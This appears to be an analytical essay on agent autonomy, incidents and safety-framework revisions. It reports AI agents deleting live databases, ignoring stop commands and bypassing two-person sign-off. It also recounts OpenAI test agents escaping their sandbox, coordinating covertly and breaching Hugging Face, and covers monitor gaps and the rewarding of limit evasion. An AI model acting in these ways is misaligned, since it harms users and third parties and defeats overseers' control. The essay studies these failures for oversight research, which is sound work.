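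Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" before releasing self-driving cars. Frequent harm is fairly easy to measure, but deaths are so rare that developers would have to drive even a safe car an impractical number of miles to show that it is safe. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular situations and pilot studies to ordinary driving, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Pilot studies and revisable rules amount to iterative deployment under public supervision.

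Ten years later, Waymo has driven far enough to settle some of these questions. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, caused serious injuries or set off an airbag. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

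Waymo supplied the mileage for these studies, but outsiders have checked the result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and picked out the crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from IIHS, the insurers' research institute that carried out the study, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

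By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, more than any figure in the table's injury and crash columns. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, but says it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

Waymo also evaluates each new version of its software separately before putting it on the road, rather than treating its past record as permission to release it. It pools the miles from many versions to measure its overall effect on safety, and it uses the crash data to check whether the evaluations before release were right.

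People who want to remove human sign-off from AI agents have very little evidence of this kind, because they lack both the number of serious harms and the number of sessions. AI companies know how many sessions they run, but they don't regularly publish how many end in serious harm, and no public agency collects data on agents' accidents as the US road safety regulator does on crashes. Anthropic came closest when it compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions, but it reported the share of harmful actions only among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, which can't be converted into a rate for all sessions.

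Counting news stories about agents that delete things doesn't show how safe agents are, because the count also depends on how much people use them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. The monthly number of incidents in a public database rose very slightly over the years, while the number per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. Similarly, if people used agents ten times as much, the number of accidents in the news could triple even as agents became safer.

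Agents also have no human benchmark. Police records show how often people crash, but nobody knows how often engineers delete live databases by hand, so nobody can say whether agents do it more. A mile on a city street is a fairly standard unit, whereas one agent session may involve renaming a file and the next moving a company's customer records. Waymo's cars also kept to surface streets in a few cities during these studies, while an agent with internet access and passwords has no such limit unless somebody sets one.

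Safety reporting for self-driving cars is also incomplete. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or new cities, and that reading every crash report by hand won't work as fleets grow. They add that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", since human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with ordinary users has the same weakness.

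Still, advocates of agents could aim for similar evidence, and for a coding agent it need not take ten years to collect. If the agent's maker published how many sessions ran under each permission setting, what serious failures it had found and how it looked for them, outsiders could do this calculation in an afternoon.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

The best measurements of how often agents exceed the authority their users gave them come from tests. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina found that agents did so in 19.2% of runs.

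Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases in which a real agent overstepped, and built 286 tasks from them, in areas from software to travel and healthcare. Each task specified what the user asked for, what counted as finishing it and which actions were off limits. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software packages, for a total of 6,864 runs. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across these combinations.

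Zhang and colleagues chose situations that had already led an agent astray and put some pressure to overstep into every task, so one in five is not an estimate of how often everyday requests end this way. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure was a malicious instruction or a forged approval. The researchers left the forbidden action possible to see whether the agent would hold back without being stopped. A real product might have blocked the action or asked the user, although the automated checks that Yang and colleagues tested let most out-of-scope actions through. Another AI model played the user. It answered only when the agent contacted it and always refused to extend the agent's authority, whereas real users are less consistent.

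Other features of the tests could have made the rate too low. Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so an agent that overstepped in some other way passed. They also limited each run to five minutes, which excluded long sessions like those in which OpenAI's model caused problems.

The comparisons within the study are more informative than the 19.2%, because they hold the artificial setting constant. Among matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient official procedure, than under malicious ones (23.5% against 17.6%). More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. That gap remained after adjusting for model and task type, but consulting the user may not have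 caused it.

Completing a task did not show that a model had behaved well, either. Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs included a forbidden action. These runs would count as successes in the kind of success rates behind the idea of a deployment overhang. Most users would also count them as successes, because they judge an agent by whether the work got done.

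Nobody knows how often ordinary tasks contain such a pressure, so the result can't be turned into a rate for ordinary use. If one task in a hundred did, and agents responded as they did in the study, they would overstep in about 1,900 of every million tasks. Most of those cases would do no lasting damage. A developer who gave such an agent 500 tasks and noticed everything it did would still have a 38% chance of never seeing it overstep.

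## What did accidents reveal, and did practice tighten afterwards?

Companies usually tightened some of their controls after a serious accident with an AI agent, but other companies rarely made the same changes. OpenAI made the largest changes, in the summer and fall of 2026, after its staff had failed to act on several warning signs.

### When the safeguard is an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. But the agent could still run commands on his live database, and it deleted the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) that he learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

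Replit accepted the blame, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. Separating the databases is a stronger restriction than a freeze typed into a conversation, because a freeze works only if the model follows it, while an agent without access to the live database can't delete it. Replit passes the third test because it restored a restriction when the evidence worsened.

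The agent later wrote that it had deleted the database without permission. Such admissions are poor evidence of why an agent acted as it did, because the model writes them after the event.

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, which deleted her email in February 2026, had the same weakness, because only her instruction to wait for approval held it back. David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, gives the episode a more sinister reading in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), emphasizing that the agent ignored her repeated commands to stop. The agent apparently lost the first instruction, which would explain why it began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. Even so, explaining the episode doesn't require assuming that the agent had goals of its own. Like a freeze, a stop command sent as a chat message depends on the system it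 is supposed to control.

Yue, whose job was to make AI do what people want, called it a rookie mistake and said she had grown overconfident because the arrangement had worked on her test inbox for weeks. This is drift through repeated use without incident. Nobody could then tighten the arrangement for everyone, because each OpenClaw owner decides which accounts to connect.

Replit's fix didn't protect anyone outside Replit, either. Nine months after Lemkin's accident, PocketOS, which used a different agent and hosting company, lost its database, again because the agent had access to live data it didn't need for its task.

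### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was supposed to fix a bug for an Amazon engineer. According to Wang and colleagues, it inherited the engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must sign off on production changes, and took an Amazon cloud (AWS) service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. *The Accountability Gap* (ARXIV OMEGA, 2026), a satirical column written by an AI, adds that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it.

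Amazon called this user error. According to the column, it said that the engineer had unusual permissions and that something similar could have happened with any tool. Amazon is right that the permissions were wrong, and its critics agree. Its claim that AI was incidental is harder to accept. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote it to do so. Here, a person asked for a bug fix and the agent chose a drastic way to provide it. An engineer might have made the same choice, but the two-person rule exists to catch such decisions.

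How the outage is labelled matters because it affects what people learn from it. If the engineer made a mistake, the company can correct one person's access without changing its view of agents. Amazon went further and said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. That is a sensible response to a warning sign, whichever explanation is right. The harm was also fairly limited, since the outage affected one service in one country.

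### Why reported incidents give no rate

Krueger called three incidents in three weeks a pattern. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, and kept 695 in which an agent had failed the people using or encountering it. They defined agents broadly enough to include the Bing chatbot and Tesla's Autopilot.

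Wang and colleagues divided the incidents by how much the agent did between points of human involvement. Autonomy was low in 453 cases, where the person took part in each step, and high in the other 242, where the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. All 12 kinds of failure the team identified occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. A chatbot that goes beyond what someone asked usually produces a bad answer or picture, whereas OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. Some high-autonomy failures also harmed people who had never used the agent, or were impossible to undo. A Google coding agent erased an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, and the drive's owner recovered little.

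One of the 12 kinds is close to drift. It occurs when permissions that people granted for one purpose gradually extend to others. Wang and colleagues call it "overextension of delegated authority" and include the Kiro outage in this category. In some other cases, supervision lapsed while the system was still working well. One driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip.

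It would be a mistake to conclude that low autonomy is more dangerous because it accounts for 65% of the incidents. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

Suppose people ran a billion low-autonomy sessions and ten million high-autonomy ones. The reported failure rates would be about 0.45 and 24 per million sessions, so high autonomy would look 53 times as dangerous. But if 1% of low-autonomy failures and 10% of high-autonomy failures reach the incident databases, because a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a bad answer, high autonomy would be only about five times as dangerous. Nobody knows the real values, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion from the sizes of the two groups.

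Even the count is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 incidents in all. The databases miss many more. In a sample of incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other 16, but only six were in both. If each had picked up cases independently, we would expect about

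20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

such incidents, while the two databases together held only 30. The real number is probably higher still, because both databases rely on news reports and tend to find the same well-publicized cases.

Wang and colleagues also excluded 52 candidates in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That makes sense in a study of failures, but it removes near misses, which would be among the most useful records for detecting drift. The databases also cover systems in use, whereas the most serious accident of 2026 happened inside a company's own tests, weeks after Wang and colleagues copied the data.

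### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests how well new models can hack to learn which safeguards they will need. In the summer of 2026 it ran one of these tests, ExploitGym, on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead they left their test environment, cooperated through an improvised message board, and between July 11 and 13 broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

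OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to follow what its staff knew and decided.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in the hacking test, which were using the board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
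| July 5–7 | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service, which had failed | Responders took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and let testing resume |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, followed by evidence that matched Hugging Face's | Staff stopped the test, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

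About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery. The agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed. On July 20, the day OpenAI made the connection, it also published its account of pausing a different, long-running model after unexpected behavior. The company evidently could act on warning signs that summer, since it did so for a model that some of its staff were using and watching, but it failed to act on them for models in a test.

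The test also lacked protections that customers had. OpenAI had turned off the safety classifiers that block hacking, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it can hack. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these tests. That gap is harder to justify, because watching a model doesn't stop it from showing what it can do. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

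That claim is plausible but somewhat generous. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so they were designed to detect behavior the company already knew about. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and when people at OpenAI received one on June 27, they correctly traced it to the agents but let the test continue.

The test made trouble more likely. OpenAI was measuring how persistent its models could be, and had given them no good way to give up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment.

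### Did people get used to the warnings, or never hear them?

This history may show normalization of deviance, in which staff had seen agents misbehave so often that forbidden internet access no longer alarmed them. The explanation could instead be structural secrecy, if the people with the authority to stop the tests never learned what others had seen.

The decision on June 27 fits the first reading better. The responders knew that agents were using an improvised channel and moving through the network, and they judged this tolerable. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem in all leading systems, so one more agent looking for a shortcut may have seemed like a nuisance. In a hacking test, it may even have looked like the behavior the test was meant to produce.

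The decision to resume testing on July 7 fits the second reading better. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They saw a compromised service, repaired it and restarted the work, which is normal after a security incident. But some of OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had noticed it in May. Apparently nobody put this information together in time.

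Part of the difficulty was deciding what kind of problem the breach was. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security team works out how an intruder got in and closes the gap, but it may not ask whether the same models will look for another gap as soon as the test restarts.

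OpenAI admitted fault in two documents published on the same day, and each supports a different reading. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is compatible with staff lacking the full picture. The blog post says they "should have" done so, which implies that somebody knew enough to act.

The public evidence can't settle how much each explanation contributed. Normalization requires repetition, so a single bad call by on-call staff isn't enough to establish it. It would help to know whether they had let similar alerts pass before, and whom the team in May had told. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigation didn't fill that gap, and the most revealing human decisions came before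 the week it covered. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study only July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In METR's statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say they spent six days at OpenAI and focused on how the agents behaved.

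The two readings also call for different fixes. If information got lost, the company needs clearer rules about who must be told about a problem. If people had grown used to the problem, telling more of them won't help much, and the company has to change what happens when nobody objects.

### What OpenAI tightened

OpenAI began writing rules for when staff must escalate misaligned behavior, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, its monitoring system now pages security, safety and research staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

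The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to continue, as NASA once did. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. If the rule had existed and covered that alert, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, which they could not have done.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the other restrictions OpenAI had introduced by August 18. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this access one type of work at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.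 OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which suggests that the company wanted to do more than look careful.

OpenAI had other reasons for the changes besides the accident. On August 7 it had concluded that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It would have needed stronger protections for Astra even without the accident at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called Astra's delay possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model specifically because of cyber risks. State officials were also investigating. By late August Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and others had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*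 (2026).

On August 26 OpenAI said the largest run would wait until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, and two days later it restarted the run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. A quick restart isn't a sign of drift if the evidence has arrived, and OpenAI did publish some. In a test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI built that test around a failure it already understood, and the restarted run was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI also hadn't said in advance what result would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it adjusted its standard to fit the schedule.

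Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay can guarantee this. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), which reports her view, notes that the public has no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time.

### A second escape in September

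The new system had a real test on September 20, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an article by an AI-written news outlet that quotes OpenAI's disclosure, reports that monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic system for stopping the run then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

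This was a huge improvement on the eight weeks it took in the summer. People noticed the warning and treated it as a reason to stop. But the 30-minute rule works only if staff can pause a model once they decide to, and for two and a half hours they couldn't. OpenAI's review also found that the monitors had missed earlier attempts by the model to use the same route. So the 15-minute figure, which measures how fast the system was when it worked, is little evidence of how often it works.

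OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. When it resumed, it trained those models without internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. The accepted level of AI autonomy has seldom fallen so clearly. Five years earlier, OpenAI had trained WebGPT on the live web, though the WebGPT team wanted a higher standard of proof for more capable models.

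### What was still in force by December

The pauses had ended by then, but most of the monitoring and isolation seems to have lasted and in places become stricter. The latest detailed public account came from OpenAI on November 18 and is summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools and still training research models without live internet access. If one of them reaches the internet anyway, the system now pauses the work automatically, without waiting half an hour for staff to decide. OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and that output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. The automatic stop when the control system is unavailable addresses the kind of failure that kept the model running in September. OpenAI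 did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach, and it was using teams of its own models to try to break out of them.

These are the company's descriptions of its own controls, and not all of the checking by outsiders has been reassuring. *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese financial news item published by 华尔街见闻 in October, reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents. That number partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searched, because it had been reviewing its models' past activity.

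The restrictions apply mainly to research. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI also released Astra with monitors that can pause a task and ask the user to review an action, but customers can still grant broad permissions. While OpenAI restricted its newest models in training, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most of its apps, so ordinary users left more decisions to models already on the market.

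There is much less evidence that other developers changed their practices because of the breach. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Looking for such cases and disclosing them is a response to a warning sign, and the cases show that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI. But in Axios's account, neither disclosure came with a pause or a rule comparable to OpenAI's. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security research firm's experts still saw no answer on what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

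OpenAI adopted most of its new restrictions voluntarily, so it can also relax them. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments. The state asked for a court order that would require safeguards.

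## Have written rules moved with practice?

AI companies could loosen most of their products' restrictions without breaking a written rule, because no rule covered those restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become capable of causing a catastrophe. Neither framework requires a person to approve what a coding agent does on a customer's computer, so Anthropic could make auto mode the default without amending its framework.

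The frameworks do contain rules about highly autonomous models and about the companies' own use of AI. Both companies have loosened some of those rules and tightened others.

### OpenAI's rules on autonomy

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published in December 2023, listed "model autonomy" as one of four risks to track and graded each from low to critical. A model had low autonomy if it could take single actions on instruction, and medium if it could chain many actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server. At the high level, it could do open-ended machine learning work that took AI a significant step closer to improving itself. At the critical level, it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape OpenAI's security or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI promised to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards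 in place.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, divided model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement remained a tracked category with thresholds. The other two became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds. They are the ability to survive and replicate, and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI said it set no thresholds for these because its accounts of how they could cause severe harm were "not yet sufficiently mature". It would decide later how long-range autonomy should affect deployment.

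This change weakened the rule for highly autonomous models. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not deploy a model with high autonomy until safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. The nearest equivalent to that level in the 2025 version is a model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A general clause still requires adequate safeguards before deployment, but the only specific measure OpenAI lists for this level is stronger security, which makes the model harder to steal but does little about how it behaves in use.

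OpenAI tightened its rules for using AI inside the company. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with high hacking ability. AI Lab Watch's critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this as much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment. But it objects that OpenAI did not specify how certain it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

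In the 2025 version, OpenAI also warned that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. That warning did not lead it to monitor the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach fifteen months later, in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). However, the breach happened during a test, and it isn't clear that a test counts as large-scale internal deployment.

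The 2025 version mentions human approval only in an appendix of possible safeguards, along with limits on internet access and credentials. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the appendix as a checklist. The appendix does suggest a demanding kind of evidence, studies showing that users "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". Ordinary approval prompts would fall far short of that standard, judging by how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers refused.

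The 2023 version also recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". In 2025 OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and focused instead on continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Such attacks test the technology, whereas drills prepare people to make decisions in an emergency. Drills are meant to improve decisions like the one on-call staff made in June 2026 to let the hacking test continue, though a drill might not have changed that decision.

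### What does the 2025 version commit OpenAI to?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they push OpenAI to act. A provision can demand an action, which leaves no way around it, or request, encourage or merely allow one. They found that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk and requests evaluations for only a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the safety advisory group and can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

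Some of the gaps concern agents. Coggins and colleagues found that the framework requests research on AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, but does not request systematic evaluation of it. The framework merely allows OpenAI to evaluate people's over-reliance on AI, or the risks that arise when several agents interact, as they did before the Hugging Face breach.

This analysis shows how weak the commitments were in 2025, but it doesn't show that they had become weaker. The clause that lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the advisory group was already in the 2023 version, in nearly the same words. Coggins and colleagues also set a very high bar. They call the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. Their point applies to the improvements too, since a stricter voluntary rule protects people only as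 long as the company chooses to follow it.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The risk condition could block most reductions, but the requirement to remain more protective ties OpenAI's standard to the other developer's. If the least careful developer relaxes its safeguards again, OpenAI can relax its own and still be the more careful of the two, so the baseline could drift even if every other company stays more careful than the least careful one.

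### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

The second version followed in October 2024. In its public log of the revisions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was minor and the reason is sensible, but relaxing a limit after missing it is also what drift would look like in a policy document.

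In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Autonomy became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. OpenAI made a similar change six months later. Anthropic's March 2025 revision defined AI research capabilities more precisely, with one threshold for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up progress.

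By February 10, 2026, Anthropic was having trouble applying the first of these thresholds. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Because it no longer fully trusted its own measurements, Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

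Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the standards for the whole industry into recommendations, put the company's commitments related to competitors in an appendix, and dropped the general promise to pause. In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause development "even if not required by the RSP". Any company is always free to do that, so the clarification mostly shows how much the original promise had changed.

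Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its rivals raced ahead. That argument is about competitors, and it would apply even if nobody had learned anything new about the dangers of AI. It may still be right, because the world may be no safer if a careful company pauses and the others continue.

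The rewrite also added requirements for Anthropic to publish safety goals and regular reports estimating the risk from all its deployed models. Outsiders review some of these reports. Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management more influence over the reviews, although Anthropic still selects the candidate reviewers.

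One of the April changes is harder to judge. Anthropic had defined a threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the substance hadn't significantly changed. But doubling researchers' productivity won't necessarily double the pace of AI progress, because researchers may still lack enough computing power. The first meaning is therefore probably harder for a model to meet, so stronger safeguards would apply later than under the second.

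### Did the revisions follow safety evidence or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues proposed testing whether revisions like these follow new safety information or competitors' moves, but left the test for future work. They expect learning to make thresholds more precise or stricter, and normalization of deviance to make the wording more permissive and entrench clauses that adjust a company's rules to its competitors. The six revisions here are too few for a statistical test, but they can still be compared.

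| Revision | Change to rules on autonomy or oversight | New safety information | Other pressure | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomy becomes a checkpoint, and evaluations become less frequent | A year's experience with the policy | A missed deadline | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Long-range autonomy has no threshold of its own, but internal use gets a new safeguard | More work on threats and evaluations | More developers and faster releases | Some of each |
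| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise to pause, but regular risk reports | A threshold had become hard to rule out | Rivals who had made no such promise | Some of each |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The trust can request an outside review | None given | None given | Unclear, though stricter |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A separate document adds levels for loss of control | None needed | New laws | Neither |
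| OpenAI, August 2026 | A rewrite begins, with monitoring already mandatory | The Hugging Face breach and tests of Astra | Investigations by state officials | Learning |

The last case is the clearest. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, after the breach and the test results on Astra. The rewrite came with a slower schedule and expensive monitoring, the opposite of what competitive pressure would produce.

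The update also came somewhat late, because OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. The existing rule for such a model was to halt development until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. Slowing development is less than halting it, but a voluntary rule did affect what the company did, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Coggins and colleagues.

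Written rules have changed more slowly than practice. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". The company was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

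The 2023 version gave a dedicated Preparedness team specific duties, including a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version assigns oversight mainly to the advisory group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The April 2025 revision fits normalization better than the August one does, but not perfectly. OpenAI cited the growing number of developers and its own faster releases, and it added the clause about competitors. One day after the revision, it released the Codex command-line agent, with a full-auto mode. The two may be connected, but there is no sign that the old framework would have blocked Codex. OpenAI also cited a year of research on how to assess risks, and the new rule for internal deployment is hard to explain as a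 concession to competitors.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved most of model autonomy out of its tracked risks. Legal requirements in California and the European Union brought a version of it back in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets those requirements, restores graded levels for autonomy under the heading of "loss of control". This covers models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. At the highest level, a model can work alone for long periods and avoid detection well enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory. They apply mainly to models it has released, and to internal use only "in some cases".

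Timing alone is weak evidence in this test, because AI companies release models so often. If rivals release important models at random, at an average rate of r a month, the chance that at least one came out in the month before any given revision is

1 − e⁻ʳ.

With three releases a month, that is 95%. Nearly every revision will therefore follow a competitive event, even if the company ignored it. Safety findings are almost as frequent. One event can also be of both kinds, since a rival that releases a dangerous model without safeguards changes both the competition and the risk. A company's stated reasons help, but it has an incentive to emphasize learning. Internal drafts would be much better evidence if they showed which changes people proposed before a rival's launch and which they proposed only afterwards.

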